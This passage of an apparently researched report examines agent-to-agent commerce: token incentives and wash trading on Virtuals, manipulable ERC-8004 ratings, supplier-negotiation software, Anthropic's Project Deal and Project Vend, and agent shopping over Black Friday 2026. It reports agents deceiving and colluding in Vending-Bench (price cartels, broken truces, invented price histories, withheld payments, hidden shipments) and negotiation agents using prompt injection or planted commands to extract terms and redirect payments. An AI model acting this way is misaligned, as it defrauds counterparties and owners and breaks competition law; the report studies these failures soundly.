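Virtuals makes most of its money from tokens. People who launch an agent there can issue a token linked to it, and Virtuals takes 1% of each trade. The dashboard shows $15.24 billion of trading in agent tokens, more than 3,300 times what agents earned by working. By Noda's figures, the project had collected $39.5 million in revenue by February 2026. Farrell attributes only about $452,000 to ACP by June, or around 1% of that total.

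This gives builders a reason to make their agents look busy, since a busy agent may attract buyers for its token. In February, Virtuals added a more direct reason by offering up to $1 million a month to builders whose agents sold services through ACP, on condition that they issued a token through Virtuals, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Virtuals unveils $1M/month incentive program for ACP-integrated builders* (2026). The first round paid out half a million dollars and produced just over $1 million in agent-to-agent revenue, according to the same outlet's *Virtual Protocol completes first epoch of Revenue Incentives for AI* (2026). Some participants tried to game the program, and Virtuals responded with an "Agent Score" meant to catch reward farming and spam.

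A builder who owns two agents could profit by having one hire the other. Suppose the job costs $100. Virtuals takes about 10%, judging by Farrell's totals, and some of the rest may go towards buying back the agent's token. The builder gets back what remains. At the first round's average of roughly 50 cents in rewards per dollar of revenue, the builder would also receive about $50, and would profit if more than half of the $100 came back.

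Noda argues that escrow limits this kind of fakery because the buyer has to deposit real money. But escrow only guarantees that the buyer can pay. If the buyer and the seller have the same owner, the money goes back to that owner, much as it does in wash trading on x402.

Sellers offer rewards too. ArAIstotle, a fact-checking agent, pays monthly rewards to agents that use it regularly, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *ArAIstotle launches usage-based rewards for verification agents*. This could be an ordinary loyalty discount, but if the reward is worth more than the price of the checks, an agent can profit by ordering checks it doesn't need.

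The January peak came before Virtuals announced its rewards program, so rewards can't explain all of the activity. But if the $4.5 million includes the first round's revenue, more than a fifth of what agents had earned on ACP came while Virtuals was paying builders to make sales. Grouping ACP's buyers and sellers by who funds them, as Ling and colleagues did for x402, would give a much better idea of how much demand was real.

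A marketplace can also create activity more subtly, through the instructions it gives agents. A listing of Virtuals' ACP tool on skills.cat instructs agents to prefer hiring a specialist through ACP over doing a task themselves. This preference for automated suppliers comes from the marketplace's own software, whereas in Critch's story it comes from the suppliers' speed. An assessor should therefore read an agent's instructions before treating its choice of supplier as evidence of competitive pressure.

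### The ERC-8004 register

An agent that wants to hire a stranger needs a way to find and judge it. ERC-8004, the public register mentioned earlier, has one part for identities, one for ratings and one for independent checks of an agent's work. Xiong and colleagues studied the first two on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026, when the third wasn't yet in use.

The inactive registrations differed by blockchain. On Ethereum, 53% of all registrations had no link to a file describing the agent, and batch transactions had created 48%. On BNB Smart Chain, most agents had a valid file but listed no service. Two templates, both advertising crypto trading, covered 85% of the agents there with usable descriptions. Bulk registration is not always suspicious. The platform Nookplot registered 6,975 identities on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses.

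Later counts are larger but hard to compare. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 identities in August, and ASPERN had counted almost 1.7 million by late 2026. Some of the increase may be real, since registering costs little. But Jin and colleagues' source was probably incomplete, because they found only 40,591 identities on Base, about 10,000 fewer than Xiong and colleagues had found there in May.

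ASPERN's figures show how far registration is from doing business:

| What ASPERN counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Agent registrations | 1,684,273 |
| Registrations with a readable description | 206,180 (12%) |
| Agent hosts that answered when contacted | 270 of 2,040 (13%) |
| Suppliers listed on Virtuals' ACP | 1,179 |
| Suppliers delivering work on Olas | 100 |
| Paying addresses that it could match to a named agent | 584 of 39,843 (1.5%) |

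These rows aren't successive stages of one group. Several agents can share a host, for example, and ASPERN elsewhere reports 575 hosts that answer. Agents can also sell without using the register. Xiong and colleagues found that none of the addresses where ACP pays its providers match the wallets that registered agents list, so an agent could earn money on ACP but appear in the register to earn nothing.

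Agents on Base had traceable x402 earnings of only $0.70 at the median and $16.74 on average. These figures exclude payments that passed through ACP's escrow or into shared wallets.

### Why the ratings can't be trusted

Anyone except an agent's owner or authorized operator can rate the agent, even without having bought anything from it. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain included no evidence of a payment or a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the type of signed USDC transfer that x402 uses, though some of the others could have paid another way.

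The register's built-in summary is a plain average, and it puts almost no limit on the size of a rating. To move an agent with *n* ratings and an average of *m* to a target score *t*, an attacker needs a single rating of

*v* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero, and submitting a rating on Base typically costs $0.0027. ERC-8004's specification warns against averaging every rating. Users are supposed to choose which reviewers to trust, but the systems meant to help them didn't exist yet.

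There were also signs that some reviewers coordinated their ratings. Xiong and colleagues flagged 90.6% of reviewers on Base because they shared an original source of funds with other reviewers. Removing those reviewers' ratings would leave 87% of the rated agents there with none. The 90.6% may be too high, since shared funding can have an innocent explanation, as it can among x402 wallets. But ASPERN also found that ratings were heavily concentrated later in the year, when ten addresses had written 38% of them and 89% of rated agents had only one reviewer.

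This matters for the production web because companies that trade only with each other need some way to choose suppliers. An agent that relied on these scores would be easy to cheat, so its owner has good reason to keep a list of approved sellers, and a person would then be involved in the choice again.

### What agents buy, and from how far down the chain

The work for sale is almost entirely digital. On Olas it includes forecasts and images. Virtuals' press release *Virtuals Protocol Launches First Revenue Network to Expand Agent-to-Agent AI Commerce*, published by SalesTechStar, lists research, software development, data labelling, marketing and financial modelling. Tempo's *Pay for agent-to-agent services* names just two providers on MPP, one for hiring agents to code, design or write, and one for email inboxes. Virtuals also operates more than 30 humanoid robots and hopes that robots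 will someday trade through ACP, which Farrell treats as a future possibility.

Most documented jobs are started by a person or an agent and involve only two agents. The investment firm RockawayX describes how someone asks Virtuals' assistant, Butler, for research or a trade, and Butler hires other agents to provide it. Four Pillars describes more elaborate arrangements, including an automated hedge fund and a media company, but only as possible uses of ACP. Developers have written demos in which a hired research agent pays other agents, but one developer controls them all. There seems to be no published record of a subcontracting chain of three or more agents with different owners.

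Such chains could still exist but be hard to see, because none of the fields that *ERC-8183* requires links a job to an earlier job that prompted it. An analyst could make a first estimate by looking for providers that hire another agent after a client has funded their job and before they submit the work. This would miss subcontractors paid by card or from another wallet, and it would wrongly include a busy agent's unrelated purchases.

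Longer chains would be a step towards closure, which depends on what the suppliers themselves buy. If the research agent earns $2 and spends $1.50 of it on model access and server time from ordinary companies, that money goes back to businesses that people run. If all the suppliers on Olas and ACP spent their income that way, their closure would be zero even if they were fully booked.

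## Procurement and negotiation by agents

Corporate procurement is how companies buy from other companies, and a production web would have to get its steel, trucks and packaging this way. The agents on Olas and Virtuals sell almost nothing physical, but large companies already let software bargain with thousands of suppliers of ordinary goods. A person usually negotiates for the supplier, and most evidence on bargaining between agents comes from experiments.

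### How an automated supplier negotiation runs

The best-documented system in use comes from Pactum, a company with Estonian founders that sells negotiation software to large buyers. Walmart was already a customer in April 2021, according to Fortune (2021). Companies could not yet deploy language-model agents, so the first version was presumably a more conventional chatbot.

Pactum concentrates on the many suppliers whose contracts are too small to justify a human negotiator's time. At Walmart, its software negotiated over equipment the retailer uses rather than products it sells, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. Most companies start with simple, repeatable purchases such as packaging or raw materials, according to MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*. These purchases are much closer to the industries in Critch's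 story than anything agents buy through x402.

Suppose a retailer spends $100,000 a year with a shelving supplier and pays 30 days after delivery. The numbers below are fictional, but the sequence follows published descriptions of Pactum's software:

1. **Permitted range:** The retailer's buyers tell the agent to get a discount of at least 1% and to agree to payment after 30 to 60 days.
2. **Opening offer:** The agent contacts the supplier and asks for a 3% discount and 60 days to pay.
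3. **Trade-offs:** The supplier's sales manager refuses. The agent offers a choice between a 2% discount with payment after 30 days and a 1.5% discount with payment after 60.
4. **Agreement:** The manager picks one, and the agent settles the deal.
5. **Escalation:** If the manager won't go above 0.5%, the case goes to a human buyer.

The two options in step 3 are worth the same to the retailer, but not to every supplier. If the retailer borrows at 6% a year, paying 30 days later saves it $100,000 × 0.06 × 30/365, or $493, about half a percent of the price. A supplier that borrows at 12% loses about $986 by waiting, so it should give the larger discount and get paid sooner. A supplier with plenty of cash would prefer to wait. A human buyer could offer the same choice, but doing so for hundreds of small contracts wouldn't be worth the buyer's time.

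### Walmart's results and who signs

Pactum reported that its software negotiated with 2,000 Walmart suppliers at the same time and saved an average of 3%. Deals took days instead of weeks, and about 75% of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a person. Results seem to have changed little over the previous two years or so, since Pactum told Fortune in 2021 that each deal improved profitability by 2.8% to 6.8%. In a later Walmart campaign on payment terms, 82% of suppliers preferred the software, according to Pactum's *Capture savings*. Procurement Magazine (2026) reported that Walmart was still using the software at scale for payment terms and discounts in July 2026.

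Nearly all of these figures come from the company selling the software. The 2,000 figure is the number of negotiations, so that round produced at most 2,000 deals.

Pactum now lists more than 50 large customers and $55 billion of "spend under management". That figure probably includes all the purchasing that customers have connected to the software, whether or not an agent has negotiated any of it. It isn't comparable to the x402 total that Hodge counted, which is about a thousand times smaller.

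In these deals, the buyer's agent has standing authority to settle terms within the buyer's limits and refers anything outside them to a person, according to *Pactum AI*, an unsigned company profile. A person still agrees to the terms for the supplier, so the deals fail the strict test for agent-to-agent trade, however large their total value.

### Purchase orders without approval

A negotiated contract usually sets the terms for later purchases, and somebody or something still has to issue the orders. Software was doing this long before language models existed. Since the 1970s, companies have used electronic data interchange (EDI), a set of standard formats for sending orders and invoices from one company's computer to another's. Many combine it with automatic reordering, which in its simplest form follows a fixed rule:

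reorder point = daily sales × delivery time in days + safety stock

If a shop sells 40 boxes a day, delivery takes five days and the owner wants 60 boxes in reserve, its reordering software orders more when stock falls to 260. The supplier's system can confirm the order and schedule the delivery without anyone at either company looking at it.

Such an order involves two owners, physical goods and no human sign-off, so it resembles the production web more closely than most x402 payments do. It still falls outside the strict count because programmers chose the supplier and set the rule beforehand.

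This older automation makes approval statistics hard to interpret. If a company reports that 80% of its purchase orders go out without human review, most of them may come from reordering rules. A useful figure would cover only orders where an agent chose the supplier or the terms and nobody approved the result. No public count of this kind seems to exist for 2026, so the share of companies that let agents issue such orders is unknown.

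Surveys of executives can't show how much companies buy through AI agents. Executives may be reporting plans for next year, and a company that already uses "AI agents in procurement" may only have a tool that drafts orders for a buyer to approve. Purchasing logs would be much better evidence, since they usually record who approved each order.

### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long market for 69 of its employees, who had agreed to hand over whatever their agents sold. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings in a workplace chat channel, haggled in ordinary language and closed deals. They couldn't consult the employees once the market opened.

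The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each. If each employee counts as the owner of their agent, all 186 deals pass the strict test, which makes this office market one of the clearest examples on record. But one company supplied all the models, recruited its own staff and gave them the spending money. Copies of Claude may also bargain less hard with each other than agents from rival companies would.

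The employees rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But the agents made some mistakes that a quick human check would have caught. One agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had. Another, while arranging an outing with a colleague's dog, wrote about its own move into a new home, as if the agent were a person. Anthropic says it doesn't recommend running agents this way outside an experiment.

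### Stronger models get better prices

Anthropic ran three more copies of the market, in which no goods changed hands. In two of the four markets, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large, since the median item cost $12. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

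Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers but $18.63 from Opus buyers. Those averages cover different items, though. In the like-for-like estimate, the buyer's model accounts for only $2.45 of the $5.55 difference.

People with weaker agents didn't seem to notice that their deals were worse. Employees rated Haiku's deals 4.06 for fairness and Opus's 4.05, on a scale where 4 is even. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. A standing mandate therefore protects owners less than it is supposed to, because an owner who can't recognize a bad deal has no reason to withdraw the mandate.

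*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had found similar gaps with models that are now several generations old. Nine models bargained over 50 real products (cars, electronics and real estate) at five different budgets. Each model played both buyer and seller against all nine, including itself, for a total of 20,250 negotiations. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated.

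Zhu and colleagues used a baseline in which DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest bargainers, played both buyer and seller. Weaker models paid 1% to 2% more than the baseline price when buying from DeepSeek-R1 and accepted 7% to 14% less when selling to it. The average price in this comparison was about $1.4 million, so real estate must dominate the percentages, and they may not apply to cheaper goods.

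The gap between models is unlikely to disappear as they improve, because an agent's advantage in a negotiation depends on how it compares with the other side's agent. If a large retailer can afford a better model than its suppliers, the suppliers will be at a disadvantage even if their own agents are excellent by today's standards.

### Overspending

Some of the agents in that study also exceeded their owners' budgets. Newer and stronger models generally did so less often, though there were exceptions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, went over budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, compared with 2.7% for o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. The much weaker GPT-4o-mini did so in 0.4%.

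All the violations came when the budget was below the retail price. When budgets were generous, several older models told the seller how much they had to spend, and the seller then asked for that amount. Some buyers paid more than the list price. Even when they avoided these mistakes, agents with larger budgets bargained less, and the average discount differed by almost nine percentage points between the most and least generous budgets.

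Even without a better model, capped card tokens and MPP's session deposits can keep an agent from spending over its limit, although the owner may still face a dispute over the contract. They don't stop the agent from overpaying within the limit. To prevent overpaying, the owner could hide the wallet's real limit from the agent and give it a lower target price.

### How much instructions matter

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, varied the agents' instructions rather than the model. They recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents met in a tournament of about 120,000 negotiations over a used chair, an apartment lease and a job offer. The lease and the job involved several issues, so both sides could gain by conceding the ones that mattered less to them.

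Agents with warm, friendly instructions reached agreement more often, which earned them more points overall in the lease and job negotiations. But they got less than other agents in the deals they reached, while dominant agents got more. A company with many possible suppliers might therefore choose a tougher agent than a company that can't risk losing a deal.

The entry that took the most value for itself used prompt injection, placing commands in its messages meant to make the other side's model obey. The commands got opposing agents to reveal what they were willing to accept, and the entry then rejected anything worse. Its opponents rated the experience among the worst in the tournament. The best all-round entry prepared a detailed plan before each negotiation and had safeguards against opponents extracting it. It reached agreement 81% of the time.

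In Project Deal, by contrast, asking agents to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or sales. This is compatible with the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues, who compared carefully written strategies across a very large number of negotiations. Anthropic relied on remarks from short interviews with 69 people, too few to detect a modest effect.

### First offers and false claims

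Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace is a simulated market in which agents also have to find each other. In the larger version, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, gave 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses an agent each. The customers wanted either Mexican food or a contractor. A customer's agent searched for businesses, asked about prices and requirements such as parking, received offers and paid for one. The score for each purchase was

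*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *V* is the value of the order to the customer (set at twice the average price), *F* is 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 if it didn't, and *P* is the price paid. If a meal costs $12 on average, buying the right one for $10 scores 14, and buying the wrong one for $10 scores −10.

When the agents started with the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total score. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced the total score by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

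Every model also strongly favored the first offer to arrive, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the market. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 agents hired contractors, and even then they accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. It is less clear how much this bias hurt customers. If the offers were identical, as the three competing businesses were in a companion test of search rankings, customers would have gained nothing by waiting.

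This is probably the most interesting result of these experiments for the production web story. Critch expects automated companies to prefer each other because faster partners are better for business. First-offer bias would have the same effect even when the faster partner is a worse choice. A supplier whose agent replies in a second would beat one whose owner replies hours later, even if the owner would have charged less. A simple remedy would be for a buyer or marketplace to require an agent to collect three offers or wait an hour before paying. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with 2026 models, so the bias may have shrunk since the original test.

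Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put false claims in their descriptions, including fake awards, invented reviews and rumors of food poisoning at competitors, as well as commands disguised as system instructions. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and the disguised commands often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune.

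By late 2025, newer models had reduced manipulation more clearly than the other problems in these experiments. But the researchers wrote the tricks in advance, and a real fraudster would keep trying new ones. Owners whose agents make thousands of tiny purchases also have a reason to use small, cheap models, which were the easiest to fool.

### Agents that run a shop

Project Vend tested whether an agent could run a whole business. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put a Claude agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, the shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss.

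The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. Loss-making weeks mostly disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Better models were part of the reason, but Claudius could also now see what it had paid for each item, and its new instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting a price.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic points out that the two agents ran on the same model and so had many of the same weaknesses. Approval by a second agent is therefore a poor substitute for human approval, at least if both use the same model.

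The agents remained naive about the law. They were ready to agree in advance on a price for onions in January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Claudius couldn't pay for stock itself, so it had to check with a person before every purchase. People also delivered the goods and filled the shelves.

Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the project had led to AI-run stores and cafes by June 2026. Alexander expected automated companies to begin by selling to people, as these businesses do.

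### Price-fixing and deceit

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench 2, a simulation that gives an agent $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make money. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the agent has to order stock, set prices and deal with suppliers, some of them adversarial. Models have become much better at it. Claude Opus 4.6 led with an average of just over $8,000 in February 2026, according to Futurism, and by September GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515.

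In the "arena" version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other. Opus 4.6 used this to organize a price cartel, much as simpler pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices high. Later models didn't improve steadily:

- In May, Opus 4.8 colluded and deceived less than its predecessors but also made less money, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*.
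- In June, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.
- In July, Opus 5 broke 11 pricing truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

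*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) retells one of the July episodes, showing how such a truce worked. All three agents were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and after the others agreed, it charged $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. The agents could report each other to "management", but management replied only that it might or might not act, and it never did. Real companies face regulators and lawsuits, so their agents might behave better. But Opus 5 once recognized that price-fixing could break US antitrust law, and later proposed similar arrangements anyway.

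The latest test was more encouraging about price-fixing. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the three models played four arena games in September without colluding. If they still formed cartels as often as Opus 4.8, which did so in a third of runs, there would be a 20% chance of seeing none in four games. At Fable 5's rate, the chance would be only 0.4%. The simulations differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the September models colluded less than Fable 5. It doesn't show whether they improved on Opus 4.8.

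Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all still deceived their suppliers. Opus made up price histories and misrepresented terms it had already agreed to. GPT-6 Sol, which won three of the four games, kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A real supplier that expected this would have good reason to demand payment in advance and the name of a person to complain to. Both demands would slow the trade between machines that Critch describes.

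## Consumer purchases placed by AI agents

Companies rarely publish what their buying agents do, but agents that shop for individuals had a fairly public test over the Thanksgiving weekend of 2026. *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes Harley Finkelstein, the president of the online-store company Shopify, calling it the first Black Friday on which agents played a real role. Companies' figures differ on how large that role was.

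### A small share of a very large weekend

Stripe recorded $20 million in agent-placed orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday in 2026. That is 0.05% of the $40 billion it processed over the same weekend in 2025. Landymore takes both dollar figures from a *New York Times* report of December 1. Agents' share of Stripe's 2026 total was probably lower. Stripe's volume grew 34% in 2025, according to eMarketer's *Stripe appraises agentic commerce landscape in 2025 annual letter*, and similar growth in 2026 would make the share about 0.037%. But Stripe also handles payments such as software subscriptions, so agents' share of actual shopping was somewhat higher than their share of Stripe's volume.

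Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) puts US online spending at about $17.5 million a minute during Cyber Monday's peak hours. At that rate, shoppers spent as much in about 70 seconds as agents on Stripe spent in four days.

Stripe's figure misses agents that pay through other companies, and it may also leave out some of ChatGPT's orders. Konrad (2026), in *Data*, reported in October that OpenAI used Link, Stripe's digital wallet, but not yet for agent shopping. OpenAI's two agents placed 20% of agent orders on the network of Forter, the fraud-prevention company. If Stripe missed all of OpenAI's agent orders, adding them in that proportion would raise its figure only from $20 million to about $25 million.

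### How 197 times can still be very little

The 197-fold growth in agent orders that Forter found is compatible with Stripe's result if there was almost nothing to multiply.

Forter doesn't publish the number of agent orders, but it approved $9.9 billion of purchases by people and agents together over those days. If agents had the same 0.05% share there as at Stripe, they spent about $5 million, or roughly 22,700 orders at Forter's average of $218. Dividing by 197 gives about 115 orders across a worldwide network of merchants in the comparable period of 2025. Even if agents had 1% of the spending in 2026, the 2025 figure would be only about 2,300 orders.

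Better detection could also account for some of the growth. Most agent orders come through a store's ordinary web pages, where Forter has to infer that an agent placed them. If Forter got better at this between the two seasons, it would have recorded growth even if agents placed no more orders than before. Forter also sells merchants protection against fraudulent agents, which gives it a reason to choose the most striking growth multiple.

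Shopify's growth figure is much lower. Sales that reached its Shop app through AI agents were about 3.3 times the previous year's, according to Ehsan, who notes that Shopify gave no dollar amount. The app may have started from a larger base, or Shopify may count sales that an agent passed on to a person.

Salesforce's measure of AI-influenced sales has a different growth pattern from all of these. It was $67 billion for Cyber Week 2025, and Salesforce forecast only 13% more for 2026, or $75.8 billion, according to TMTPost's *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元* (2026). That is faster than the 6% growth Salesforce expected in online sales overall, but it looks like the growth of an established business such as product recommendations.

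The growth rate of visits from AI tools to US retail sites has fallen sharply. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) gives Adobe figures that put this traffic 91% above 2025 and 1,373% above 2024. Together these imply growth of about 670% in the first year, compared with 91% in the second. The growth rate of agent-placed orders could also fall once such orders are no longer rare.

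### How each agent buys

Six agents placed essentially all the agent orders that Forter recorded in the week to November 29:

| Agent | Company | Share of orders, last 7 days | Share of orders, 90 days | Average order, 90 days | Where it checks out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | Meta | 53% | 47% | $229 | Store's pages |
| Grok | xAI | 19% | 15% | $283 | Store's pages |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 18% | 25% | $238 | OpenAI's ACP |
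| Instinct | Instinct | 6% | 8% | $230 | Store's pages |
| ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI | 2% | 3% | $235 | Store's pages |
| Google's agent | Google | 2% | 2% | $116 | Google's UCP |

Meta's personal assistant Muse, introduced in September 2026, changed how agents shop. The share of agent orders placed through stores' own pages rose from 15% in the week of September 7 to 80% in the week of November 23. Total agent orders grew sixteenfold over roughly the same period, so orders through store pages must have grown about 85-fold and orders through protocols about fourfold.

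An agent that can operate a web page can try to buy from almost any store, including those that haven't adopted a protocol. Payment is harder, and Muse, Grok and Instinct all use Link for it. According to Stripe, Muse can pay with a shopper's saved details at more than a million businesses that accept Link. Elsewhere, Link gives Muse a single-use virtual card.

Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, a guide for developers, and Link's help pages describe the steps of such a purchase:

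1. The shopper asks for something, and the agent finds it and fills a cart.
2. The agent sends Link a "spend request" with the amount and a description of at least 100 characters, which should name the item and the seller.
3. The shopper approves or refuses the request. Approval takes a face scan, a fingerprint or a passkey, and a request that gets no answer expires after 30 minutes.
4. Link releases a single-use card number or a payment token to the agent.
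5. The agent pays. If tax or shipping takes the price above the approved amount, it has to ask again.

With Muse, the shopper gives this approval in the chat. A person therefore probably approved the total for each of the purchases of more than $10,000 that Stripe saw on Black Friday, so they are weak evidence that anyone let an agent spend that much without approval.

The approval covers the proposed amount, but Link holds shoppers responsible for whatever their agent buys, even if it accidentally buys a different product from the one it showed them. Approving $131 for running shoes therefore limits the shopper's possible loss to $131 but doesn't guarantee that the agent will buy those shoes.

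ChatGPT's checkout and ChatGPT Wallet also ask for confirmation, so in late 2026 the leading shopping agents normally required approval for each purchase. That may change. When Link launched its wallet for agents, Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay* announced plans to let people set spending limits and decide when an agent could act without asking. Link's page for companies that build agents, *Give your agent a wallet you control*, already advertises a choice between approving each amount and approving a budget.

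Shoppers already seem to be using agents for more than trivial purchases. The average agent order on Forter's network during the season was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Over 90 days, travel orders averaged $509 and food delivery orders $119. A few expensive orders pull these averages up, since 72% of agent orders were under $200. The pattern makes sense if agents save the most effort on purchases that need research, but it also makes mistakes more expensive.

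### Instant Checkout and the closed stores

OpenAI had tried to handle the whole purchase inside its chatbot a year earlier, when it launched Instant Checkout in September 2025. The service started with US sellers on Etsy, and OpenAI said more than a million Shopify merchants would follow. Few of them went live, and by March 2026 OpenAI was leaving more of the checkout to the merchants. The underlying protocol survived, and ChatGPT still placed 18% of agent orders on Forter's network in Thanksgiving week. That was down from 25% over the full 90 days, but total orders grew so much that the number placed by ChatGPT probably rose.

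Merchants had to join Instant Checkout, and they can also block agents that use their store pages. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) found retailers divided. The shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases. Tapestry, which owns the handbag brand Coach, sells through Google's AI tools but doesn't let agents use its own checkout. Amazon blocks outside agents while it builds its own. According to Ehsan, eBay, United Airlines and Kohl's limit or block what agents can do.

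Amazon has good reasons for this. An outside agent that compares ten stores skips the advertisements and recommendations on Amazon's pages, and whoever runs the agent learns what the customer wants. Amazon also has its own assistant, and Wahba cites an estimate from the consulting firm Kearney that it supported $12 billion in extra sales in 2025, or 2% of Amazon's business. Meta wants some of the same revenue, since Muse is free and Meta hopes to cover its costs with fees on the purchases Muse makes.

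Amazon's blocking of AI agents is a small test of the competitive pressure in Critch's story, and so far Amazon hasn't visibly suffered. PYMNTS reports that about 61 million US consumers start their shopping research with AI, yet 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases ended on Amazon's own website. People evidently ask a chatbot what to buy and then go to Amazon themselves. But Amazon loses few sales by turning away agents when they account for only 0.05% of spending. The test will mean more if agents reach 5% or 10% and Amazon still blocks them.

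Smaller sellers already face a milder form of this pressure. Finkelstein told investors that agents "reward specificity", meaning that they pick the listing they can read most clearly. Shopify has turned more than a billion product pages into structured data to make them easier for agents to read, and 74% of its AI-attributed purchases in the third quarter came from outside its 100 largest product categories. A shop with clear data can take sales from one with a better product but a vague description. This resembles the production web's preference for automated partners, except that people can still run the shop as long as machines can read its listings.

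### Orders through Qwen and Alipay

Order counts in China may be far larger than those in the American data. In January 2026 Alibaba connected its Qwen chatbot to its shopping, travel and food-delivery services, with payment through Alipay. In February it reported more than 120 million orders in six days of a Lunar New Year promotion. Alipay reported a similar number of AI payments for a week that month, and the two counts probably overlap heavily. By comparison, $20 million at Forter's average order size is about 92,000 orders.

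The promotion explains much of the difference. Alibaba set aside 3 billion yuan for it and gave away bubble tea, among other things. The budget comes to 25 yuan, or roughly $3.50, for each of the 120 million orders. The result shows that a great many people will order through a chatbot when the drink is free, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would trust an agent with $218. Many of the orders also may not count as agent-placed, because the customer chose the drink and confirmed the payment, and Qwen replaced only the menus in between. A count from an ordinary week without vouchers would be far more useful.

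Cheap orders like these might also explain why two Western figures conflict. Ehsan reports that the consulting firm Bain estimates that agents make 0.4% of the world's online purchases but only 0.2% by value. That would make the average agent order half the size of an ordinary one, whereas Forter finds it is more than twice the size. Both could be correct if Bain's total includes many small purchases in Asia and Forter's network has few of them.

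Bain's estimate is also hard to reconcile with Stripe's. If agents accounted for 0.2% of the $357 billion in sales that Salesforce forecast for Cyber Week, they spent about $714 million, and Stripe handled less than 3% of that. Purchases in China could explain some of the rest, as could a looser definition of an agent purchase.

### Wrong purchases and limited trust

In the autumn of 2026 Visa sent 22 personal agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Each agent made 15 shopping trips, and Wahba reports that only 57% of the 330 trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or didn't know what to ask, such as whether a television had to work with a games console.

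The 57% success rate probably understates a little how well agents served shoppers. It is an average over 22 agents, but three companies' products placed about nine in ten of the orders on Forter's network, and the popular agents may well be better than average. It is also much easier to choose the wrong television or laptop than the wrong detergent refill. But the 57% counts suitable suggestions as successes, so agents actually bought the right product on at most 57% of trips.

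Asking shoppers to approve the total wouldn't catch most of these mistakes. A shopper who sees a $480 television can tell the price is within budget, but may not notice that the television lacks a feature the agent never asked about. The shopper finds out at home and has to return it.

Surveys show that people trust AI much more with advice than with money:

- 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for holiday shopping over the Thanksgiving weekend, according to the National Retail Federation survey in Bisaha (2026), in *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*.
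- 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them, according to Wahba.
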